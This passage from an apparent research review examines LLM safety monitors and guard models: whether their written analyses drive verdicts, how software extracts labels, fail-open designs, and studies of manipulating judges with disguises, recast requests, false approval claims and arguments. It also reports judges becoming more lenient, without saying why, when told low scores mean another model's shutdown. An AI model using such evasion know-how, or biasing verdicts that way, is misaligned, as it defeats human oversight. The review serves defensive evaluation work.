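Na also states the claim formally, as a probability of at most ε that the analysis overturns the guard's first-glance verdict, the one it would give from the input alone. Na takes the 5.08% as a measurement of ε, but redrawing only compares verdicts given after an analysis. Suppose a guard would pass a disguised request at first glance but detects the disguise whenever it writes an analysis. Its verdict after an analysis is always "harmful", so the flip rate is zero even though the analysis reversed the first-glance verdict every time. Measuring ε requires comparing the same guard's verdicts with and without an analysis.

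In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how thinking affects a related decision, whether a reasoning model itself refuses a request. They gave four open models thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority decision differed between the two modes for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

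The same models looked very stable when the researchers cut each analysis off after 20% of its length and resampled eight final answers from that point. The researchers measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is twice the flip rate, and it was below 0.2 for every model, so the flip rate was roughly 10% at most. Stability under resampling therefore does not guarantee that removing the thinking would leave the decision unchanged.

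Thinking made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, and made the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse both, so the changes were not clear improvements. A test of accuracy alone may miss the effect of an analysis, because the analysis can influence decisions without making them better.

### Replacing or fixing the analysis

Han and colleagues use a more direct test in which they insert opposing reasoning. They also require the altered output to be consistent, so a model that changed its answer without giving a reason would fail.

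Another approach holds the reasoning fixed and examines the answers that could follow. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool that computes bounds on the probability that a model's answer is safe, given a particular chain of reasoning. For each task, the researchers sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts from two open models. On prompts about toxic content, among chains in which the model decided to refuse, 5.8% for one model and 3.0% for the other still led to an answer that the tool certified as risky. On secure programming, the figures were 22% and 49% of the chains in which the model had drafted safe code.

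The difference between tasks is a reason not to apply either figure to monitors. These models were writing replies and programs, which leave more room to depart from the reasoning than a one-word label does.

### What the information argument proves

Na gives a mathematical argument as well. Let X be the input, R the analysis and T the true label, meaning whether the request really is harmful. The guard writes R from X, and the randomness in its sampling has nothing to do with T. Once X is known, R therefore provides no further information about T:

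I(T; R | X) = 0

Here, I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Na calls the result "almost definitional" and accepts that an analysis could still make a decision easier to compute. In long multiplication, for example, the written steps add no information about the product that the two numbers did not already contain, but most people need them to get the answer.

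Na's equation concerns the true label, but an attacker wants to change the guard's verdict, Y. The relevant quantity is therefore I(Y; R | X), which can be large. Suppose a guard tosses a fair coin to decide whether to write "this is fraud" or "this is harmless", then copies that conclusion into its verdict. The analysis provides no information about whether the request is harmful, so the equation holds. But the analysis completely determines the verdict, so I(Y; R | X) is one bit.

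Even I(Y; R | X) can miss a real dependence. If a guard always chooses the most probable next word, each input produces exactly one analysis and one verdict, so I(Y; R | X) is zero even if the guard derives its verdict entirely from its analysis. A researcher would have to change the analysis to detect the dependence.

### Training a guard without an analysis

In the main experiment, Na used GuardReasoner's training data to train one version of a small Llama model to write its reasoning before the verdict and another to give only the verdict. Na trained each version three times on the same schedule. Over 13 public test sets, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

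On T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats this only as supporting evidence, because T5 may have had particular trouble generating long text. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model of a different type that classifies the whole input in one step. Its F1 was 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the published one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner.

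These results count against the claim that a guard must reason to do well on standard benchmarks, but they don't show whether a guard that wrote an analysis used it to reach its verdict. Two guards can have the same F1 score and make different mistakes, and one of them may depend on its analysis for every verdict.

The comparison also covers only small models and mostly simple labelling tasks. Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much, and expects reasoning to help more with policies that require several steps. This fits Sreedhar and colleagues' finding that reasoning improved accuracy mostly on custom policies.

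### Reading the decision early

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal state at that point. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the eventual verdict, from a weighted sum of those numbers.

Na trained a probe on the guard's state at the moment of the verdict and then applied it to earlier points in the analysis. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict was fixed before it wrote the analysis. But the average would also stay the same if, during the analysis, confidence rose for half the inputs and fell equally for the other half.

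Ri and colleagues used a probe to predict refusals from the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that did not, the probe identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The first word itself was a poor predictor. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

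A verdict can be predictable before the model has reached it. A person could predict the verdict on an obvious phishing request from the request alone, even if the guard needed its analysis to decide. Ri and colleagues accept that some prompts are clear enough for an early decision to be harmless.

They therefore also tested apparent changes of mind. Three commercial models labelled each sentence of the thinking as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the lean reversed, the researchers cut the text off before and after the reversal and sampled 100 final answers from each point. About 74% of the reversals occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the model appeared to be deliberating when the outcome was nearly certain. In the rest, the outcome was still open.

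Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found cases where the verdict changed during the analysis. They stopped the analysis after each token and measured the probability that the model would answer "unsafe". For a harmless prompt requesting a video script about making money with AI tools, that probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end of the analysis, which included speculation about scams. Without its analysis, the model would probably have allowed the request.

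The average probability also rose across other harmless inputs that the models wrongly flagged, including for a guard trained on the GuardReasoner data. Some of this rise follows from how the researchers chose the cases, because the probability must have risen for any harmless input that started with a low one and ended up flagged. The results still show that an analysis can change a verdict for the worse, at least on some inputs.

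Changing a model's internal state gives better causal evidence than reading it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek-14B judging security problems. Probes could recover the content of the model's reasoning from its internal state. But they outperformed text-only classifiers by no more on the model's own reasoning than on another model's analyses, so they may have detected what the model was reading rather than what it had computed.

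The researchers then removed the internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it is suggestive evidence that the content of the reasoning affected the verdict.

### Harm that a guard represents but does not block

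A guard can fail to use information even if it writes no analysis. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues tested two such guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They presented each request in plain text and in 19 disguised forms. They trained a probe on the plain versions, used it to estimate whether the guard had represented the harm in the disguised ones, and compared this estimate with the guard's verdict.

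In the largest early result, a probe suggested that Llama Guard represented the harm in 77 of 100 requests written in one disguise, though it blocked none of the 100. The probe had probably responded to surface features of the text, because the language model on which Llama Guard is based could not decode that disguise at all.

The probe had also seen the plain version of every request it was scoring, so it could recognise a request without detecting harm in it. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by training the probe on half the requests and testing it on the other half. One disguise, which altered only the surface of the text, still gave a clear result on both guards:

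| Guard | Harmful requests blocked | Represented but not blocked, before correction | After correction | Range across repeated splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 2 to 16 |
| WildGuard | 71 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 2 to 14 |

The corrected cases resemble under-enforcement, except that the finding is in the guard's internal state, where a reviewer cannot read it. The evidence is correlational even in the clear cases. For real ciphers, the probe gave no reliable reading, so Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the guards failed to represent the harm or represented it and passed the request anyway.

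### Where a judgement becomes a label

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied the last step, in which a model turns an internal judgement into an answer. It tested five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on five tasks: grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, which answers are better, and the sentiment of customer reviews. The models judged the same material in two formats, as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a category such as yes or no.

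For each format, the researchers traced which of the model's internal components influenced the answer. The components that mattered in both formats, mostly in the middle and later layers, formed a shared evaluator. Those that mattered in only one were formatters, which translated the judgement into the required kind of answer.

Switching off the shared evaluator made the models' ratings collapse. The models also lost some factual knowledge, but four of the five generally lost less than when the researchers switched off the same number of random components. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, so its evaluator was less separate from the rest of the model.

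The researchers then copied the evaluator's activity from a run with a top rating into a run that would normally have ended in a negative category. If the evaluator carried the judgement and the formatter could use it, the answer should have become positive. The share of answers that did so varied widely:

| Model | Sentence follows from another | Sentences are similar | Positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
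| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the formatters, which seemed to have particular difficulty when three labels competed. But they acknowledge that the evaluator's own activity may depend on the format in some models.

This could explain why a monitor writes a correct analysis but gives the wrong label. The model may have judged correctly but lost that judgement in the last step. The evidence for monitors is indirect because the experiment traced judgements that went straight to a rating or category, with no written analysis. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test a monitor in the exact output format they plan to use. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into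 a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the choice was between similar and dissimilar.

### What judges lose without an explanation

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, most judges chose between answers less consistently when they did not explain their decisions. They changed their preference more often when two answers swapped places, and their preferences among six answers formed less coherent rankings.

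On harder questions, one judge, Qwen3-30B, became 52% less consistent, while another, DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

The two set-ups differed mainly in whether judges were told to omit the explanation, so the explanations probably affected the verdicts. Consistent judges can still be wrong, but across 13 judges, those with less coherent rankings also made more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.88). It is therefore plausible that explaining also made individual judges more accurate.

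Chegini and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the GuardReasoner data and measured its accuracy with and without reasoning. Before this training, accuracy was 77.7% with reasoning and 80.0% without. Afterward, it was 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without, so at least 3.7% of the verdicts must have differed between the two. Training on written analyses thus raised accuracy with reasoning and lowered it without, which suggests that the guard had come to depend on its analysis. Na's version without reasoning was trained from the start to give verdicts without an analysis, which may be why it lost no accuracy.

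### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

The advantage of reasoning disappeared when Chegini and colleagues allowed few false alarms. At its default setting, their trained classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones, too many for a service with millions of users to block. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, which is the probability of "unsafe" above which a text is flagged. When they set the cut-off to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

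Reasoning pushed the guard's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so wrong verdicts looked as confident as right ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless requests and can tolerate ten false alarms. If the analysis has pushed 150 of those requests above 0.99, the operator must set the cut-off even higher, and the guard will miss many harmful requests that also scored about 0.99. Without reasoning, doubtful cases more often received intermediate scores, which made them easier to separate with a cut-off.

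Na found a similar gap at the same 1% limit, with recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard, which does not reason, and 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The two guards also differ in design, so the comparison by Chegini and colleagues better isolates the effect of reasoning.

Part of the loss is recoverable. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, telling the reasoning model QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%. For the task of checking whether source documents supported the answers, Chegini and colleagues averaged the model's scores from runs with and without reasoning. The averaged scores gave 58.0% recall at the 1% limit, compared with 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without.

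All of these adjustments to the cut-off require access to the model's probabilities, so a program that receives only the printed word "safe" or "unsafe" cannot make them.

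## How software reads the verdict

In label extraction, ordinary software reads the verdict out of a monitor's text. The program may find no label or pick up the wrong one, even when the monitor's analysis and label are both right.

### From text to label

The simplest extractor searches the text for a keyword. This is fragile because one label often contains another, as "unsafe" contains "safe" and the Nemotron guard's "unharmful" contains "harmful". A pattern is more specific because it also describes where the label should be, such as after the word "Verdict:" or inside double square brackets. With structured output, the monitor writes the analysis and the verdict in separate fields, in a format such as JSON, and the program reads the verdict field by name.

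Suppose a photographer asks for advice about a wedding, and a monitor writes these three lines:

> "Shoot the bride" could sound unsafe, but the user is a photographer.
> Verdict: safe
> A request about weapons would be unsafe.

| Extraction rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the word after "Verdict:" | safe |
| Take the last label in the text | unsafe |
| Accept a label only if it is alone on the last line | unreadable |

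All three rules are reasonable, and the last two suit a monitor whose instructions tell it to finish with its verdict.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found the same problem in real outputs when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One task asked models to put a standard code describing a software flaw's severity on the last line. One extractor read only that line, while another took the last code anywhere in the text. The two disagreed on 30.4% of the outputs in which at least one of them found a code. For the model Primus-Merged, they disagreed on 96.5%. One of its outputs gave the correct code and then unrelated text, so the first extractor found nothing and the second found the right answer. These outputs came from models under test, but a monitor's output passes through the same kind of software.

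A program can also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each label instead of parsing the text it writes. It must read these probabilities at the right position, which for a reasoning monitor comes after the analysis. Researchers once recorded a guard's block rate as zero because they had read the probabilities at the wrong position.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether software reads its answer from probabilities or from text. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when Berriche and colleagues ranked the answers by probability and 45.7% when they extracted an answer from its text. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with ranking and 85.9% with text, perhaps because ranking gave it no chance to reason first. Ranking also hides failures to give a verdict. If a monitor assigns a probability of 2% to "safe", 1% to "unsafe" and most of the rest to the first word of a refusal, the program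 still returns "safe".

### Which formats models produce reliably

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models to judge 15 harmless items in four formats. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included a valid JSON record somewhere in their output. Only a few consistently returned JSON with no other text, and asking for the verdict at the end gave mixed results. The two more successful formats were also easier to satisfy, because the parser accepted a label or record in any position.

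The researchers kept the 30 models that produced valid JSON at least 90% of the time. The models they dropped were all very small, with at most three billion parameters. But larger models could make formatting errors too. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put spaces inside labels, and the researchers kept it only by making their parser more tolerant. The sample was small and newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested, so the results are a better guide to small monitors than to current large ones.

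Models made more formatting errors on harmful material. On the full datasets, most of the 12 models that remained formatted about 99% of their outputs correctly. But when the prompt included worked examples, models with up to 32 billion parameters often formatted only 74% to 85% correctly on a set of jailbreak attempts. Each case contained two questions and two answers, and this complexity may have contributed. Some models, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to judge harmful text, which left no verdict to extract. Others invented a label, such as "somewhat_similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not_similar".

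A monitor's unreadable outputs may therefore be most common on the inputs it exists to catch.

### A verdict that never arrives

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had two judges compare pairs of answers and state a verdict in ordinary text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict was unreadable in about 24% of calls, compared with almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5. The failed outputs reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict, although an explanation for this task typically takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes this to Gemini repeating the same text over and over because its reasoning budget was very small, at 128 tokens. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying the budget.

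Retrying each failed call once would reduce the failure rate from 24% to about 6% if failures were independent, but they were not. Most items had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, so a minority of items must have accounted for most of the failures, and one item failed all ten times. Ayyagari found nothing that the difficult items had in common.

In the cybersecurity audit, by contrast, GPT-5.4 graded the ten models' answers in 486,620 calls, and its output was valid JSON in 100% of calls on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% on open-ended ones. Much less could go wrong, because each record contained only the extracted answer, a verdict and one short sentence of justification, in that order. A monitor that writes a long analysis before its verdict is closer to Ayyagari's set-up.

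The audit also found that software can extract an answer when the model has produced none. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests. The benchmark's program stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% from accidental matches. After Berriche and colleagues raised the limit, it scored 81.4%. A monitor's extractor could make the same mistake if it searched for "safe" and received an error message containing "safety".

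### Failing open and failing closed

When a monitor crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable, the system must either fail open and allow the request, or fail closed and block it.

The effect depends on how often outputs are unreadable. Let r be the monitor's recall and q its false-positive rate on readable outputs, and let u_h and u_b be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that lead to unreadable ones:

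| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | (1 − u_h) × r | (1 − u_b) × q |
| Fail closed | (1 − u_h) × r + u_h | (1 − u_b) × q + u_b |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 80% of the harmful ones when its output is readable. If 2% of outputs are unreadable in both groups, blocking those requests (failing closed) stops two more harmful requests than allowing them (failing open), but also blocks 198 more harmless ones. Most operators of a general chatbot would consider that a poor trade. But if 20% of the harmful requests lead to unreadable outputs, recall is 64% when the system fails open and 84% when it fails closed.

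During a monitor outage, a system that fails open runs with no monitoring, and one that fails closed stops serving anyone. An attacker who could make the monitor's outputs unreadable would get requests through a system that fails open. The attacker could also disrupt a system that fails closed for other people, for example by writing a document that their agents read. The better choice therefore depends on the action. Blocking an agent's irreversible payment until someone can check it may be justified, but blocking every recipe request during an outage probably is not.

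A program can also fail open without anyone intending it to. Triton AI's sample program blocks only when the "violation" value is 1, so it would treat a misspelled or unexpected value as permission.

### How published pipelines treat unreadable output

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used GPT-4o mini to judge whether models answered safely when given the same prompts many times. The instructions asked for JSON, but nothing enforced that format. The software removed any formatting marks, took the first span of text between curly brackets, parsed it and corrected small variations in the field names. If this failed, it searched the text for one of the allowed labels. If that failed too, it recorded "unknown", which counted as a failed safety test.

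None of the 72,620 outputs ended up as "unknown", so the cautious rule never affected the results. An output was marked "unknown" only if every step failed to read it, so the zero doesn't show how often the keyword search supplied the label or whether those labels were correct. The rule also had little downside in an evaluation, where an unreadable output would have lowered a model's score without blocking a user.

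*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, by Shavit (2026) of the security company Silverfort, describes a detector meant to screen the input to an AI agent. It divides a text into segments, has a language model judge each one, and flags the whole text if any is judged malicious. When the software cannot parse a judgement, it records the segment as "SAFE" with a confidence of 0 and the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." Another step replaces any wording in the explanations that mentions a parse failure.

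At that stage, the detector fails open: it treats a segment as safe if it cannot read the model's judgement. Other segments, or later rules that examine the whole text, can still flag the input. But the final record may not show the failure, because the detector assigns an initial confidence of 0 to every text it considers safe. Someone reviewing the decision could not tell whether the model had cleared a segment or its judgement had been unreadable.

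A third approach excludes unreadable outputs from the calculation, which can make a result look much better than it is. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule scored it at 100%, although its accuracy over all the questions was 0.2%. For the same reason, a guard's published recall means little unless it includes the harmful requests for which the guard returned no usable verdict.

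### Remedies and their limits

Schema-constrained output prevents many parse failures. As the model generates text, the software rules out any token that would break the required format, so the verdict field can contain only an allowed label. Ayyagari adopted this for Gemini and required the Claude judges to submit the same fields through a tool, keeping the explanation before the verdict. At least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark.

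The constraint does not guarantee a complete record, because a model that repeats itself inside the explanation field can still reach the token limit. Ayyagari therefore infers that the constraint also made Gemini less likely to start repeating itself. Restricting the format may also change how a judge reasons. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only options, a model that would otherwise have refused or expressed doubt must choose one, which replaces a visible failure with a label that may be arbitrary.

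The monitor's software can use a separate "unreadable" state to record that it has no verdict. A different rule then determines whether to try another monitor, ask a person, or block the action. Broadwater's "unknown" label preserves the fact that there was no verdict, which Shavit's default discards. The operator still has to choose what happens next, and people can review only so many cases.

Operators can also track how often parsing fails. Ayyagari's software stopped an experiment if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run were unreadable, with a stricter limit of 0.5% after the first run. A live service cannot simply stop, but it can raise an alarm. It should count failures separately for different kinds of input, since the rate could be 1% overall but 20% on jailbreak attempts. The count still misses outputs from which the software extracts the wrong label, such as an error message that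 would have been read as a verdict because it happened to contain the letter A.

Finding those errors requires testing the extractor. Berriche and colleagues manually checked a random sample of 80 decisions by GPT-5.4, which both extracted and graded the answers, and found no mistakes. They then drew 120 harder cases from outputs in which it had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple pattern-based extractor. It was right on 113 of these, or 94.2%. It sometimes credited an answer that the model had never settled on, and sometimes missed one that the model had given. The random sample contained too few difficult outputs to reveal these errors. Comparing two extractors on the same stored text is an easy way to find such outputs, though it misses errors that both make. In a live system, programs that need the same label should share one parser.

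None of these remedies ensures that the label follows from the analysis. In one of Biskupski and Kleber's examples, a user asked how to steal valuable artwork, and the model under test declined. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, returned a valid record with "not_illegal", one of the allowed labels. Its explanation praised the reply for avoiding illegal content, then criticised it for including information that someone could misuse, although the reply contained none.

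## Evidence from deliberate manipulation

When an attacker gets a monitor to label a harmful request "safe", the written analysis may have changed along with the label, or it may not have. Take a message that imitates a bank in order to collect passwords. Each invented analysis in the table ends in the same wrong verdict, "safe":

| What the manipulation changed | Analysis |
|---|---|
| The analysis, and the verdict followed | "This is a bank's routine notice to its customers." |
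| Only the verdict | "This imitates a bank in order to collect passwords." |
| The verdict, for a reason that the analysis leaves out | "The message is short and polite." (In fact, a false claim that another filter had approved the message tipped the verdict.) |

Only an analysis that identifies the fraud would show that an attacker can target the label separately from the analysis. No published study appears to have isolated this outcome in a monitor under attack. Most studies record whether the verdict changed but not the analysis, so their results could belong in any row of the table.

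### What attack studies count

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 works on LLM judges and security, selected from 863 that were screened. Nine of the 45 are about attacks. In eight of these the judge is the target, and in the other the attacker uses a judge to refine an attack on a different system. The survey lists how each study measured success, for example by the share of attacks that worked, the rise in scores or the drop in detection. None of the listed measures compares a judge's explanation with its verdict.

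Wei and colleagues altered only the surface of harmful text and lowered detection by an average of 12% across ten safety judges. One judge's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

Zhao and colleagues found that judges approved answers with almost no content, sometimes at rates of 80% or more. They attribute this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given. Such a judge might write out a correct solution and then approve an answer that contained none, which would resemble a correct analysis followed by a wrong verdict. But the survey reports only the study's rate of false approvals, so it doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

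Other attacks need access that outsiders normally lack, such as control over the judge's training data or grading rules. Ding and colleagues lowered judges' accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% by making small changes to the rules, while the judges still did well on the usual benchmarks. A monitor with a distorted policy could apply it correctly, so its analysis and verdict would agree.

The broadest comparison in the survey is RobustJudge, a framework for testing judges automatically. Al Masoud and colleagues describe it as covering 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 models. The choice of prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A shift that large could raise an attack's success rate from 20% to 60%, so a result for one template is a poor guide to a monitor that uses another. Judges were also easier to manipulate on tasks such as translation than on mathematics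 and logic.

The current version of *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, the RobustJudge paper by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), covers 8 defences and 13 models. The team gave judges deliberately poor answers and tested whether an attack improved the result. When the judge compared two answers, the attack succeeded only if the judge preferred the poor answer to a good one, but when it scored a single answer, any rise in the score counted as a success. A rise from 2 to 4 out of 10 would therefore count, even if the operator's pass mark was 6.

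Li, Xu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for judges built on reasoning models. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most resisted better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. These models were not acting as monitors, and neither study shows that writing an analysis protects a verdict.

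### Changing the decision without changing the facts

A changed verdict can be correct. If a customer adds that a parcel arrived broken, a refund the system first refused may become justified. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) argue in *Same Facts, Different Decision* that many attack studies overlook this. In one earlier attack, an independent check found new facts in 99 of 125 successes, so some of the changed decisions may have been correct.

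Their own study holds the facts fixed. Let F be the facts of a case and R the rule that the question sets. The correct decision is then

D* = R(F)

An outsider's comment that changes neither F nor R cannot change D*. If the model decided correctly before receiving the comment and decides differently afterwards, the new decision must be wrong, so researchers do not have to judge it on its merits.

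The team tested typed decision models, which return only a probability, an option or a score. The comments could include arguments about how to interpret the facts but no new facts. A separate language model, which did not know the correct decision, rejected comments that broke this restriction. The simulated attacker could query the target up to 100 times per case and see its probabilities, which is more than many real attackers could do.

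Across three benchmarks, the comments changed 34.7% of the correct decisions made by Jev, a typed model from the company TypeSafe. On five other models, they changed between 47% and 67%. The rate for Jev was 2.8 times that of the strongest earlier attack, counting only successes that added no facts. An earlier study had steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions by inserting explicit instructions, so a model that resists direct commands can still be swayed by argument.

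These models write no analysis, so the result cannot show whether a label is easier to shift than the reasoning behind it. If one of these arguments misled a reasoning monitor, the monitor's analysis would probably repeat the argument, and the wrong verdict would follow from that analysis.

Wang, Chi and Jiang also tested a defence, the Provenance Gate, which has the model decide again without the outsider's comments. If the comments changed the decision, the gate keeps the one the model made without them. It blocked every attack the team replayed, with at most one extra query, but it needs a trusted record of the case. A monitor often has no such record, because the suspicious message is the very thing it has to judge.

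### Judges and classifiers under the same attacks

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, sent the same manipulated inputs to eight systems under one policy. The systems were Jev, five LLM judges from the GPT and GLM families, and two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The success rate is the share of harmful cases that a system had flagged without the manipulation and then let pass with it:

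| Task | Manipulation | Jev | GPT judges | GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking user requests | Direct commands and stated excuses | At most 1% | At most 6% | At most 6% |
| Checking user requests | Recasting what the request asks for | 9% | 54% to 56% | 15% to 28% |
| Detecting phishing emails | Combined false claims of earlier approval | 29% | 28% to 33% | 8% to 11% |

No design was the most robust on every task. False claims of approval that worked on phishing emails had no effect on Jev when it checked user requests. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev does well when there is a clear rule to check and less well when it must weigh several cues.

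Llama Guard 3, a purpose-built classifier, had the worst single result. It detected 52 of 100 phishing emails without manipulation, but after the researchers added one sentence about the emails' purpose, it missed 62% of those, leaving about 20 detected. The same kind of sentence made Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag text in a test on injected instructions, so the two classifiers did not share this weakness.

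The team also sent unmanipulated inputs again to measure how often each system's decision changed without an attack. The LLM judges' decisions changed in 4.0% to 8.6% of cases. Jev's changed in 1.0% of cases when it was checking requests, and neither Jev's nor Llama Guard 3's changed on phishing. An apparent success rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that an attack works on an LLM judge, but the 62% for Llama Guard 3 is far outside its normal variation.

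The 54% to 56% figures for the GPT judges warrant more caution because the recast message asks for something less harmful than the original, so a judge that lets it pass may be right. Li, Huang and colleagues point this out, and they did not measure how the main model would have replied.

A wrong verdict is more dangerous when the monitor is confident, because many operators send only doubtful cases to a person. Jev initially flagged 79 harmful requests. When these were recast, its decision became more lenient on 19, and it passed seven outright. Its confidence was low on all seven, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a reviewer would have caught them.

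The study compares decisions and probabilities, not explanations. It shows that manipulation can change verdicts in current systems, but it doesn't show whether the LLM judges' analysis also changed, stayed the same or was absent when their verdicts changed.

### When the explanation changes with the verdict

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests a setup closer to that of monitors that explain their verdicts. The researchers challenged a moderation model's correct decisions with objections in the style of a human annotator. They then showed the model its original decision, the objection and its final decision, and asked it to explain. They sorted the explanations by whether the model accepted the objection, reread the content or stood by its original decision.

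The explanations depended on the kind of objection. When objections disputed where the line between hateful and harmless content lies, the model Qwen3-8B more often gave a new reading of the content in its explanations, in up to 33.9% of cases on one dataset. When objections gave reasons, it more often accepted the other side's view. When the researchers combined both kinds of objection, the model accepted the other side's view in 60.5% of explanations on another dataset and kept its own view in 29.0%.

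Most of these explanations therefore contained no correct analysis to contradict a wrong verdict. But the model wrote them after its final decision, so the percentages are not evidence about what a monitor would write before deciding.

*Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes a related manipulation in which untrusted text leaves the model's instructions unchanged but adds false decision criteria that lead it to the wrong label.

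An explanation can also move when the verdict does not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* had judges compare pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program. The researchers hid the labels, showed the true ones, swapped them, or replaced them with official-looking badges that carried no information. Where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, they measured how far the explanation had drifted. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed

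drift = (1 − cos(e, e′)) / 2

Here e and e′ are the vectors for the explanations with hidden and swapped labels, respectively. The drift is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

The study found that the judges' decisions and explanations adapted substantially to misleading labels and empty badges. If a monitor's analysis changed but its label stayed "unsafe", nothing would get through. The analysis could still mislead someone who reviewed the case later, and a program that compared it with the label might report a contradiction even though the label was right.

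### When the explanation leaves out the cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges become more lenient when they are told what their scores will lead to. They gave three judges the same 1,520 replies, which ranged from plainly safe to overtly harmful, and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The neutral version did not mention any consequences. The other three told the judge one of the following about the models under evaluation:

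- Consistently low scores would lead to retraining.
- Consistently low scores would lead to permanent shutdown.
- Consistently high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

The judges then called replies unsafe slightly less often. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the message, but the paper's detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give smaller average falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The share of replies judged unsafe fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, message, benchmark and type of reply, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10.

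The largest fall on these benchmarks came when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged borderline replies. Its share of "unsafe" verdicts dropped 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, a difference of about 15 of the 150 replies. The judge had been told that high scores meant release, although the paper's discussion attributes the fall to the threat of shutdown. On the other safety benchmark, the same message made this judge slightly stricter on all four types of reply. The largest fall is therefore a poor guide to how strongly such messages affect judges.

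DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the three that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The researchers searched this reasoning for words and phrases connected with the consequences and found none. The paper gives the number of judgements searched as 4,560, but its tables list only 3,460.

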